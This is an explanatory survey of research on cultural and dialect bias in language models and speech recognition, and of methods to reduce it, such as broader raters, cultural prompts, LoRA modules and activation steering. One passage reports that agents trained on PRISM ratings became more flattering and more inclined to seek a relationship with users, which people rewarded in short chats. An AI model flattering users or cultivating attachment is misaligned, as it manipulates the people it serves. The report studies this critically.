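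A reward model can score well for the wrong reasons. Most of the models relied more on surface signs, such as the language of the text or an explicit cultural label, than on the cultural content. To reduce this reliance, the researchers developed Think-as-Locals, which trains a model to write down criteria grounded in the culture before it judges, and they report that it helped. The questions on values come from the World Values Survey, so a reward model that does well on them may simply favour each country's majority view.

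### Which countries an agent names by default

Not all of an agent's cultural leanings come from preference training. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions, such as which traditional dances exist, in each of 24 languages and told the models to choose a place themselves. Another model then identified the countries in each of the 253,440 answers.

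Most answers named a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan was named most often by five models and the United States by two, and the two tied for Gemini. Excluding languages for which they were home countries, Japan averaged 577 mentions per language and the United States 414, or about five and four per hundred of each language's 10,560 answers. In English, however, Japan appeared 2,893 times, or about 27 times per hundred answers, more often than the United States, which appeared 2,028 times.

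Answers in languages with little web text covered far fewer countries. The models named an average of 157 places in English but 41 in Assamese, where 83% of answers were limited to a home country. This local focus may suit someone asking about local food, but not a student who wants examples from around the world.

To find out when the leaning appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open models before and after post-training, using only the English questions. Per hundred usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while those of the United States fell slightly, from 28 to 26. Mentions of India, Mexico, Russia and Egypt also fell. Average raw counts per model rose for both Japan (148 to 341) and the United States (299 to 343), but these are harder to compare because the pretrained models failed to give a usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, and the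 finished models to only 13. The finished models named more countries in total, but seven of the eight spread their mentions less evenly.

Four models from the OLMo family, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, show where most of the change occurs:

| Mentions in 1,320 answers | Japan: pretrained | Fine-tuned | Finished | United States: pretrained | Fine-tuned | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
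| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The largest jump came with supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Later training moved the numbers up in some models and down in others, but never restored the original spread. The pretrained models needed a different prompt, with worked examples, because they can only continue text. The change of prompt probably doesn't explain the jump, since three of the finished models showed similar leanings with that prompt too.

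A developer who finds such a concentration should therefore first look at the example answers used for fine-tuning and count the countries in them. If these examples are the cause, recruiting different raters will not remove the concentration. The concentration can also limit what raters can express, because they usually choose between answers that a fine-tuned model has written.

### Recruiting raters in more countries

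Developers can start by recruiting a wider group of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the online platform Prolific. They designed samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity. They recruited the rest through 33 separate national studies, which kept the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating that part of the sample. Participants talked with 21 models, often about values or controversial topics, and gave 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the rater.

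Two years later, 530 of them returned to test what their ratings had achieved. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had them talk, without knowing which was which, to four agents:

- an ordinary Llama model
- one trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together
- one trained to adapt to each person's own ratings
- one that received a written description of the user.

Participants preferred both trained agents to the other two. Adapting to the individual improved surprisingly little on training with the pooled ratings. This is encouraging for developers who can't collect data on every user, but it doesn't prove that the variety of raters caused the gain. To show that, the researchers would also have had to train an agent on the same number of ratings from a narrower group.

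The trained agents were also wordier, more flattering, and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues warn that the traits could do harm over time. Recruiting a broader range of people gives more of them a say, but it does not correct the weaknesses they share, such as a tendency to reward flattery.

A sample drawn from many countries can still be narrow. Everyone in PRISM spoke English, and the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. A rater in Mexico who works online in English may have more in common with a rater in Canada than with a farmer in Oaxaca. When the researchers grouped the conversations by topic, they found some differences between demographic groups, but people of varied backgrounds had raised every topic.

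### Showing raters more varied answers

Raters can only choose from the answers they see. If both answers to the grieving user are secular, raters who want a religious one have to pick a secular one, and the reward model learns nothing about their preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday chatbot requests, participants chose between answers written to reflect different values along the two axes of the World Values Survey map. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models.

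In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. Sampling four answers from a model, as developers usually do to collect preferences, produced at least one traditional answer in only 15% of cases and at least one that stressed economic or physical security in 30%. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help.

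A short instruction asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers then tested whether training could steer a model towards each kind of value. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance, even when the samples came from all 21 models. Models trained on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and also judged the results, so the experiment shows that the data can carry such preferences but doesn't show that real users would be happier.

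The team used this method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how much they disagree before averaging their choices. A language model still writes the alternatives, which is a weakness. If its traditional answers are caricatures, traditional raters can only choose between a caricature and an answer that ignores them. People who hold the views in question should therefore write some of the options.

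The survey also provides the best evidence against treating each country as culturally uniform. In all five countries, most people's preferences lay near the middle of the map, but substantial numbers fell in each of its four quarters. An agent tuned to the average preferences in Italy or India would suit neither the devout nor the secular people there.

### Separate and weighted rewards

Another approach trains a reward model for each group. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues did this for seven countries with PRISM data. They started from a general reward model and first removed the choices it already predicted correctly, in order to concentrate on what was distinctive about each country. They then gave each remaining choice a weight:

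weight = e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / T), but never more than 1

Here r is the general model's score and T is a constant. With T = 1, a choice counts for 0.37 if the general model scores the chosen answer one point below the rejected one, and for 0.05 if the difference is three points. The reasoning is that a small disagreement is probably a real cultural difference, while a large one may be a mistake or an extreme view.

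With a small reward model, the method correctly predicted 63.4% of a country's choices on average, compared with 58.6% for the general model and 62.1% for ordinary training on all the country's choices. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the country's data at all. The largest gain over ordinary training, almost seven points, was in Mexico. With a larger and newer reward model, weighting alone gained 0.15 points over ordinary training, and adding the filter made the results worse.

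Oh and colleagues also compared the scores with national opinion surveys. Average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, but the comparison covered only four countries, which they chose partly because the method had worked best there. Similarity fell slightly in Australia.

The weighting also has a drawback for the people the method is meant to serve. Where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the tuned version matched the raters' preferences in only 29% of cases, and weighting without filtering lowered this to 18%. The researchers intended this as a safeguard against extreme or harmful preferences. But a community's strongest disagreements with the mainstream may be the ones it cares about most, and the formula cannot distinguish them from errors. A developer could ask several members of the community to judge these cases again before reducing the weight of those cases.

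National averages can hide minorities. All the data were in English, including the data from Chile, Mexico and Israel, and some national samples may have been small, since a country needed only just over 20 participants to qualify. The developer also has to decide which reward model to use for people living abroad, such as a Chilean in Toronto.

### Maximising the least satisfied group's reward

A single agent can also take several groups into account. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward can represent conflicting preferences, and proposes to learn one reward for each group and then train the agent to

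maximise: the lowest average reward of any group − β × drift

This approach applies the same idea to preferences that group DRO applies to losses. It comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

In the example of the grieving user, suppose each group's reward is 1 for the answer it wants and 0 for the other, with no drift penalty. If the agent gives A in a share p of its replies, the secular group's average reward is p and the religious group's is 1 − p. The lower of the two is highest at p = 0.5, so the agent gives each answer half the time, even though the secular group is four times as large. Religious users get the answer they want half the time, rather than never as under the pooled reward, but the share of all users who get the answer they want falls from 80% to 50%.

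The method works better if a third answer is available, perhaps one that offers comfort and asks what has helped the user before. If both groups gave it a reward of 0.7, the agent would always choose it, because no mixture of A and B gives both groups more than 0.5. More varied candidate answers therefore reduce how much reward the majority loses under this objective.

The objective compares rewards between groups, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score in one group would make that group look very satisfied without changing the choices the formula predicts for it. Developers first need a common scale, such as how often each group prefers the agent's answer to the same fixed answer.

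The choice of groups matters even more. Suppose the developer groups raters by country, and in each of two countries 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Both countries' reward models will give A an advantage of ln 4. Optimising for the least satisfied country then favours A, whichever country that is, and with a low β the agent gives A almost every time. The 20% in each country who prefer B are no better off than under a single pooled reward. To protect them, the developer would have to group raters by what they choose, which requires many choices from each person. The median contributor made 67 comparisons in *Community Alignment*, compared with 19 in PRISM.

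Even then, the agent has to find out which group a new user belongs to. Participants in *PRISM-X* favoured systems that ask for their preferences over those that infer them from demographics or past chats.

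## Correcting a model that is already trained

Most developers build on a model that another company has trained, and what they can correct depends on their access. A firm that uses the model through a provider's interface controls only the text it sends and what it does with the reply. Some providers also train a copy of the model on a customer's examples. To change the model's internal calculations, a developer needs its weights (the numbers set during training) and a computer large enough to run it.

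### Naming a culture in the prompt

The easiest correction is a cultural prompt, which tells the model which culture's outlook to adopt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that in 2024 tests by Tao and colleagues, such prompts helped with most countries but did not remove the models' Western default.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models with public weights. They asked the same ten survey questions with and without the words "You are a citizen of" and a country's name, and measured each model's distance from that country on the map of cultural values. They also had a program search for a better instruction. A second language model proposes instructions, the program tries each one on a set of countries, and it keeps the one with the smallest average distance.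 The researchers then tested the winner on countries that had played no part in the search. The average distances were:

| Model | No country named | Country named | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country cut the distance by 29% to 56%. The optimised instruction reduced it further for four models but did worse than naming the country for Llama 3.3. The search also needs a capable model to propose instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the result was often no better than simply naming the country.

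Much of the gain comes from moving models away from their Western starting point. The optimised instruction moved GPT-OSS 120B 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States, which it already resembled more closely. Eren and colleagues warn that some instructions improve the average while making results worse for particular countries, so developers have to check each country separately. Several wordings are also worth testing, because Nguyen and Ahmad note that models' answers to questions about values can shift with superficial changes to the prompt.

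These experiments treat the model as a survey respondent, but an agent in Amman has to advise Jordanians, and answering a survey much as they would does not guarantee good advice. In the mental health test described earlier, *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, cultural prompts also changed the models' assessments, but the effect seemed to vary from one model to another. The developer also has to know which country to name in the prompt. A guess based on the user's language or location will be wrong for many migrants, and even a correct guess gives a user from a minority the majority's outlook.

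Changing the language of the prompt doesn't remove the bias either. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 everyday questions in Chinese and 100 in English about food, festivals, manners, habits and customs, none of which assumed a particular culture. When they asked in Chinese, between 38% and 48% of the answers leaned towards East Asia, depending on the method the model used to prepare its answer, and 8% to 14% still leaned towards the West. East Asian answers will suit some people who ask in Chinese, but switching to Chinese prompts mostly replaces one cultural default with another instead of producing balanced answers.

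### Adding local sources

A prompt alone can only draw on what the model learned in training, but retrieval can add new information. A search program finds passages related to the user's message and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. If an agent has little information about Louisiana cooking, the developer could connect it to recipe collections and newspapers from Louisiana without retraining the model.

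In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 180,992 Wikipedia passages labelled by region and 962 entries on taboos, covering ten regions of East and Southeast Asia. They used this material to write realistic test conversations. It could also be given to a trained agent, but they did not measure whether that improves the agent's advice.

In one of their conversations, a Malaysian Chinese father wants a hotel to host the tea ceremony at his child's wedding. He first asks what to get in writing, then mentions ritual items, and only in his third message brings up incense, which may break the hotel's fire rules. A search based on his first message could easily miss the most important passage, so the agent should search again as the conversation develops or ask about the ceremony early on.

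Retrieval brings its own biases. The search program may fail to match a question in dialect with a source in the standard language, and a collection written by outsiders may contain caricatures of the group. A developer can check for these problems by asking the model the same questions with and without the sources and having members of the community compare the answers. Retrieving facts about a group's food or festivals is also unlikely to stop a model from rating someone lower for writing in a dialect.

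### A debate among cultural personas

A developer can call the same model several times to produce and combine different points of view. In Multi-Agent Cultural Debate, which Tan, Jiang and colleagues propose, five copies of a model each play a person from a different region: the West, East Asia, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Each copy answers the question, then reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground while keeping what is particular to its culture. A final call merges the five revised answers into one. Each reply therefore takes eleven calls, which adds cost and probably delay.

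The researchers measured how many of the final answers had no cultural leaning, in two ways. First, eight language models each judged the answers separately. Second, a panel of judges with different cultural personas voted on each answer. For GPT-4o in English, the percentages of neutral answers were:

| Judge | Ordinary answer | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 88 |
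| GPT-4o | 60 | 94 |
| Qwen 32B | 51 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 21 |
| Mistral | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 70B | 10 | 11 |
| Average of the eight | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Panel vote | 69 | 86 |

Both methods indicate that debate helps, but their results differ by 21 points on the ordinary answers and 28 on the debated ones. Ratings from single judges vary far more. Given identical answers, Llama rated 10% as neutral and GLM4 rated 99%. Debate barely changed the ratings from three of the judges and lowered those from DeepSeek-R1.

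The vote hides this disagreement without resolving it, and its rules favour a verdict of "no bias". A tie between "no bias" and a particular bias counts as "no bias". "No bias" can also win with a minority of the votes when the judges who consider an answer biased disagree on whether the bias is, say, Western or East Asian. To find out which judge to trust, the developer would need people from several cultures to rate a sample of the same answers.

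The gains also vary by language and model. In Chinese, the panel's figure rose from 77% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 73% to 75% for a small Qwen model. With 100 questions and a single run, changes this small could be due to chance. The number of rounds had a large and uneven effect. In a test on the English questions with one judge, the neutral share was 53% after one round, 80% after two and 64% after three. A developer who adopts the method should repeat this test before settling on two rounds.

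The personas are also very coarse. A 30-year-old health worker in Nairobi represents Africa, and an urban planner in Amsterdam represents the West. Debate suits a question such as "What do people eat at weddings?", where a range of examples is useful. But an answer that mentions five regions may not help someone planning her own wedding. Tan, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not the best goal for every task or user.

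### Small modules trained on paired contexts

Developers who have the weights can train a small module and leave the rest of the model alone. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, A and B:

output = W x + (α / r) × B A x

The rank r sets how thin the tables are, and α sets how strongly the module acts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The original weights are kept, so the developer can remove the module or swap it for another.

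*CoCoA*, the method whose two targets appeared earlier, trains such a module to prefer local items when the text names a culture and to stay neutral otherwise. Lee and colleagues show the model the same two items in both situations. In each training step, it scores the rice drink sikhye and espresso after a sentence about Korean dessert drinks, and then again after a sentence about drinking alone at home. To stop common words from winning automatically, they adjust each score for how probable the item is without any sentence:

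score = log p(item after the sentence) − a × log p(item alone)

The constant a controls the size of the adjustment. The gap is the score of the local item minus that of the foreign one. Training then reduces two losses:

loss with a cue = ln(1 + e^(−gap/τ))

loss without a cue = (gap/κ)²

Suppose both gaps start at zero and the constants τ and κ are 1. If training makes sikhye more probable everywhere and both gaps rise to 3, the first loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, but the second rises from 0 to 9. To keep both losses low, the model has to raise the gap only where the cue appears. A third term penalises the model if the gap without a cue moves far from its original value.

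The researchers tested four models in Arabic and nine Asian languages, using sentences and items absent from the training data. With a cue, the share of comparisons in which the Western item scored higher fell from 43% to 24% on average. Without a cue, it averaged 50.2%, against a target of 50%. Results varied widely by model and language. In the five languages reported in most detail, the share with a cue fell from 42.6% to 10.1% for Mistral, but only from 45.3% to 31.7% for Gemma 3. In Vietnamese, Llama 3.1's share without a cue rose from 19.7% to 36%, still below the target.

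A comparison with BiasEdit, a method for removing social stereotypes, shows why the pairing matters. Lee and colleagues adapted BiasEdit to cultural items and trained it only on sentences without a cue. For Llama in Korean, it reduced the Western share from 47.0% to 20.8% with a cue, but also from 49.4% to 21.8% without one. The model had learned to favour Korean items whether or not the sentence contained a cue. With *CoCoA*, the Western share was 3.6% with a cue and 51.3% without one. When the researchers removed the loss for sentences without a cue, *CoCoA* developed the same fault, and Llama's Western share without a cue fell to 37.0% across the ten languages.

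General ability hardly suffered, with Llama losing at most 0.38 percentage points on five standard tests. But the evidence of cultural improvement comes entirely from filling gaps in sentences, which doesn't show that an agent would plan a better Korean meal. The test also recognises only clear cues, so it may miss a strong hint that doesn't name a country, such as a user writing that she will bow to her grandparents on New Year's morning. Every comparison was between a local item and a Western one, so the module might still confuse Korean with Japanese culture. Seven of the 40 combinations of model and language needed their own settings, so a developer who adds a language has to check it separately.

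Modules can also target a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* mentions LoRDD, a dialect adapter that other researchers built to help a model predict the target word in conversations from a game. The paper notes that adding dialect examples to the ordinary training data instead can reduce accuracy in the standard variety. A separate adapter avoids this if the developer switches it on only for the dialect, which requires either a reliable way to recognise the dialect or a setting that users control.

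### Fine-tuning on the worst-served people

Fine-tuning can improve how well an agent helps users in realistic conversations, as well as its choice of words. Tan, Zheng and colleagues generated 274,295 practice dialogues in which the model playing the assistant was given the user's background, the relevant taboos and the criteria for success. They then trained models on the best 27,860. These models gave better help in similar conversations without being given this information, and improved on separate tests of cultural knowledge and safety. Other models played the users and scored the help, although the researchers also compared the scores with human judgements.

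A developer with less data might concentrate on the people whom the model serves worst. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tried this with 63 personas, each a combination of country, sex, age group and education. The countries were China, Slovakia and the United States. Each model answered 100 times as each persona, rating the importance of God in its life from 1 to 10, and the study compared the answers with those of real people in the same group:

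distance = (1/9) × Σ | F_people(k) − F_model(k) |, for k from 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers that are k or lower. The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 1 if every answer in one set is 1 and every answer in the other is 10.

Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst on five American personas. The study trained a LoRA module on the most common answers people in these five groups gave to 236 other survey questions, none about religion. Training took less than 14 minutes. The average distance for the five then fell by 16.8%, and all five improved, although the training did not include their answers about God.

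But Bielik's answers for people elsewhere had changed too. The distance rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas, by 50.2% on average, and fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak ones, by 10.4%. Many Americans in the survey rate God as very important and most Chinese respondents do not, so a general shift towards higher ratings moved the model's answers closer to the Americans' and further from the Chinese respondents'. Slovaks benefited by accident because their average rating is close to the American one. The five worst-served personas were now all Chinese, four of them over 65, and none had been among the original five.

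Measured by its worst-group result, the model had become less fair. The new worst-served persona, an older Chinese man with little education, had a distance of 0.439, while the highest among the original five had been 0.365. The average distance over all 63 personas also rose slightly, by about 0.013. The study's overall test for side effects showed no statistically significant change among the 58 personas outside the training, because the Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese loss.

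The same procedure failed with a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3-4B. Its five worst-served personas were Chinese, and training it on their answers increased their average distance by 13.9%, while the distance for American personas fell by 13.5%. The model's smaller size may explain the failure, but Qwen also started much further from its targets and had fewer training examples.

These findings come from one survey question and five personas for each model. The training method may also have contributed to the problem, because it used only each group's most common answer and so taught the model nothing about how opinions vary within the group. A developer could include answers from the other groups in the training and penalise the model for moving away from them, much as *CoCoA* penalises changes where there is no cultural cue. Whatever the method, developers should compare results before and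 after training separately for each group, including groups the training was not meant to affect.

### Steering internal activations

Activation steering changes how a model processes text without further training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer every token has an activation, a list of numbers that represents the token in context. If versions of the same sentence in two dialects produce consistently different activations, a developer can calculate the difference and add it to the activations while the model is running. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applied this method to six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using matched pairs from its corpus of tweets.

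The first step finds the dialect direction. The researchers fed each model the openings of 7,000 pairs in African American English (AAE) and in standard English, and recorded the activation h of the last token at every layer. For each layer l, they subtracted the standard version from the AAE version and averaged the result:

d = average of [ h(AAE opening) − h(standard opening) ]

They then scaled d to a length of 1 to get v, which points from standard English towards AAE. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single tweet, such as its subject, and leaves what the pairs have in common.

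Next, the researchers selected the layers, because some affect the choice of dialect more than others. They took 1,200 sentences with clear AAE features, such as "finna", and added random noise to the numbers representing those words. They then ran each altered sentence through the model repeatedly, each time restoring the original activation at a single layer and position. If restoring a layer's activation made the model more likely to continue in AAE, that layer probably carries information that affects the choice of dialect. They kept the four layers with the strongest effect and gave each a weight, w, proportional to that effect.

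During use, the program adds the direction to every token's activation h at these four layers:

new h = h + β × w × v

The weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a strength β of 0.6, the program would add steps of length 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06.

The last choice is the steering strength, β. The researchers tested values from 0.1 to 1 on 1,000 validation pairs and chose one between 0.6 and 1 for each model. Too much steering damages a model's handling of standard English. At full strength, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation after a standard opening only 68% of the time, down from 89%, and its perplexity on standard text rose from 26.5 to 45.2. The same strength did little harm to Llama 3.1 70B.

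They then compared steering with other methods on 2,000 new pairs. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening. The last column gives the corresponding percentage for standard English before and after steering.

| Model | Unchanged | Prompt with four examples | LoRA | Steering | Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 89.1 → 88.7 |
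| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 | 79.7 → 78.2 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 88.6 → 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 75.5 → 72.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 82.9 → 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 88.6 → 87.7 |

Steering added 18 to 24 points, LoRA 6 to 12, and the prompt with examples 5 to 10. A plain instruction to treat the two varieties as equivalent added only 2 to 6. Most models lost little performance in standard English. Perplexity on standard text rose by less than 5% in five of them, but by 19.4% in Phi-3. On samples from two tests of general knowledge and mathematics, scores changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction, which is within the margin of error.

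The absolute percentages deserve little weight. When the researchers cut the sentences in the middle instead of at a change of meaning, Phi-4's figure without steering rose from 40.1% to 60.1%, apparently because the unmatched continuations fitted badly. The comparison between methods is sounder, because all were tested on the same items. Steering also did better on a steadier measure, the difference in probability between the two continuations. It reduced the preference for standard English by 7% to 21%, compared with 3% to 10% for LoRA.

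Choosing the layers carefully accounts for only part of the benefit. Steering four random layers achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in Phi-4, but less than a third in Llama. A developer without time for the tracing experiments could therefore start with random or middle layers and measure the reduction.

Steering also made the models' judgements of sentiment more consistent. Phi-4 gave the AAE and standard versions of a tweet the same label in 86% of pairs, up from 74%, and Llama did so in 65%, up from 51%. LoRA raised agreement by at most five points. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since a model could mislabel both versions.

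Three native speakers of AAE also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which were which. They judged the steered continuation closer to the writer's dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one closer in 9.8%. They found exaggerated dialect in 5.1% of the steered texts and 35.2% of the unsteered ones, so steering seems to have reduced caricature. The three speakers belonged to the research team, so a test with outside readers would be more convincing.

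Many AAE speakers prefer standard English from an agent, at least in formal settings, but steering moves the agent's writing toward AAE. Steering suits a tool that continues a person's own text, or an option that users can turn on or off. Adding the direction to every conversation by default would impose the imitation that several people interviewed by Basoah and colleagues disliked.

### Translating the dialect first

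The opposite approach is to translate a user's dialect into the standard form before it reaches the model. Developers can do this without access to the model's internals. If the model handles standard English better, translation can restore the accuracy that dialect speakers lose. It can also remove the dialect features that trigger covert bias in a hiring agent, which applicants may well welcome.

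The benefit depends on how accurate the translator is. If it puts the cook's "I been running the kitchen" into the past tense, the model receives a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning and no sign of an error. The agent also loses the user's tone and any sign that they want to continue in the same variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translation erases the dialect instead of reducing the bias against it. The model's bias is unchanged, so it will still treat any dialect the translator misses as badly as before.

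The objection is strongest where people see the changed text or where their own words matter, as in a writing tool or a complaint. It is weaker when the program uses the translation only to look up opening hours. In either case, the developer should keep the original message, give the model both versions, and check with the user if the two might differ in meaning. Steering does not change the user's words, but few customers of a commercial model can use it.

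### Comparing the methods

The measured gains below come from different tests, so they cannot rank the methods against one another.

| Method | Access needed | Measured gain | Side effect | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompt | Text sent to the model | 29–56% shorter distance to countries' average values | Treats the user as typical of a country | Some countries end up further away |
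| Retrieval of local sources | Prompt and a searchable collection | Not measured in *CultureConverse* | Longer prompts; brings in the sources' stereotypes | Search misses dialect questions or late details |
| Debate among personas | Eleven calls per answer | Neutral answers up from 69% to 86% by vote, or from 47.6% to 57.6% by single judges | Higher cost; one persona stands for a whole region | Judges disagree on whether answers improved |
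| Translation into the standard form | Text sent to the model and a translator | Depends on the translator and the task | Erases the user's variety | Speakers find that the meaning has changed |
| *CoCoA* module | Weights and training | Western items preferred despite a local cue: 43% down to 24% | At most 0.38 points lost on general tests | Share without a cue moves away from 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the worst-served | Weights or a training service | 16.8% shorter distance for five personas in Bielik | 50.2% longer distance for Chinese personas | A new group is worse off than the old one was |
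| Activation steering | Weights and control of the running model | AAE continuations after AAE openings up by 18–24 points | Up to 3 points fewer standard continuations after standard openings; worse fluency in Phi-3 | Standard English deteriorates as strength rises |

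## Fixing speech recognition and content moderation

If speech recognition garbles a user's words or a moderation filter blocks them before they reach the language model, correcting the model does not help that user. Developers can test and replace both components without changing the model.

### Counting misheard words

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is the word error rate. An auditor compares the recogniser's transcript with one that a person made, and counts the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). If the person's transcript has N words, then

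word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a man who speaks African American English (AAE) phones a restaurant's agent and says "My brother not coming Friday". The recogniser returns "My brother is now coming Friday". It has added one word and replaced another in a five-word sentence, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. Adding "is" does no harm, but replacing "not" with "now" reverses the meaning, and the agent adds a guest to the booking instead of removing one. Because the rate counts both errors equally, developers should also measure how often the agent takes the right action.

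### Old and new recognisers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had rates of 27% and 15%. The error rate was above 50% for 23% of Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

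The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region might explain part of the gap. But error rates rose with the number of AAE features per word. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, error rates were close to those for the white speakers in California.

Speech recognisers have since become much more accurate, but not equally so for everyone. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. The gap of under six points is much smaller than the 16 points of 2020, although reading aloud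 is easier to transcribe than an interview. But Black speakers' error rate was 3.0 times that of white speakers, compared with 1.8 times in 2020. Developers should report both the difference and the ratio, since the oldest of the nine models had the smallest ratio but an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers.

Results for small groups need more caution. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined the same collection of recordings and found that some subgroups had too few speakers for a reliable result. Error rates were higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, probably because of who happened to take part.

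Gaps in error rates between accents do not reliably shrink with each new release. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard American or British accent with the worst-recognised accent in each set. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it declined significantly over time in only two sets. In one set, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the OpenAI model released before it. Meta had built MMS to cover more languages and did not test it on English accents. Of the 61 evaluations in the developers' reports on these systems, only 12 took accents into account at all. A firm should therefore rerun its own tests for each group before upgrading its recogniser.

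Everyday speech is even harder to recognise. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested current commercial and open systems on spontaneous speech from YouTube. The lowest error rate for Egyptian Arabic was 37%, compared with 8% on an older test of sentences read aloud. Noise and overlapping voices account for some of that difference, as well as dialect. The lowest error rates were 7% for Indian English, 24% for Scottish English and 51% for Moroccan Arabic. For Chinese dialects, where the researchers measured errors by character instead of by word, the lowest rates were 6% for Cantonese and 43% for Gan.

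No system was best for every group. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest error rate on Arabic from the United Arab Emirates (26%), but its error rate on Moroccan Arabic was 71%, 20 percentage points higher than the best system's.

### Errors of sound and errors of grammar

A speech recogniser combines the sounds it detects with estimates of which words are likely to follow one another. It can get either wrong, and fixing each kind of error requires different data.

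Koenecke and colleagues attributed the racial gap in error rates to pronunciation. When Black and white speakers said the same 206 short phrases in identical words, error rates were still about twice as high on average for Black speakers. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) also held grammar constant, using recordings of single words spoken inside the phrase "write … today". Four commercial systems averaged 20% errors for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The study had only four speakers in each group and tested systems from 2022, but the speakers in the recordings that Ginjala and colleagues used also read set sentences. Together, these studies show that pronunciation alone can produce a gap.

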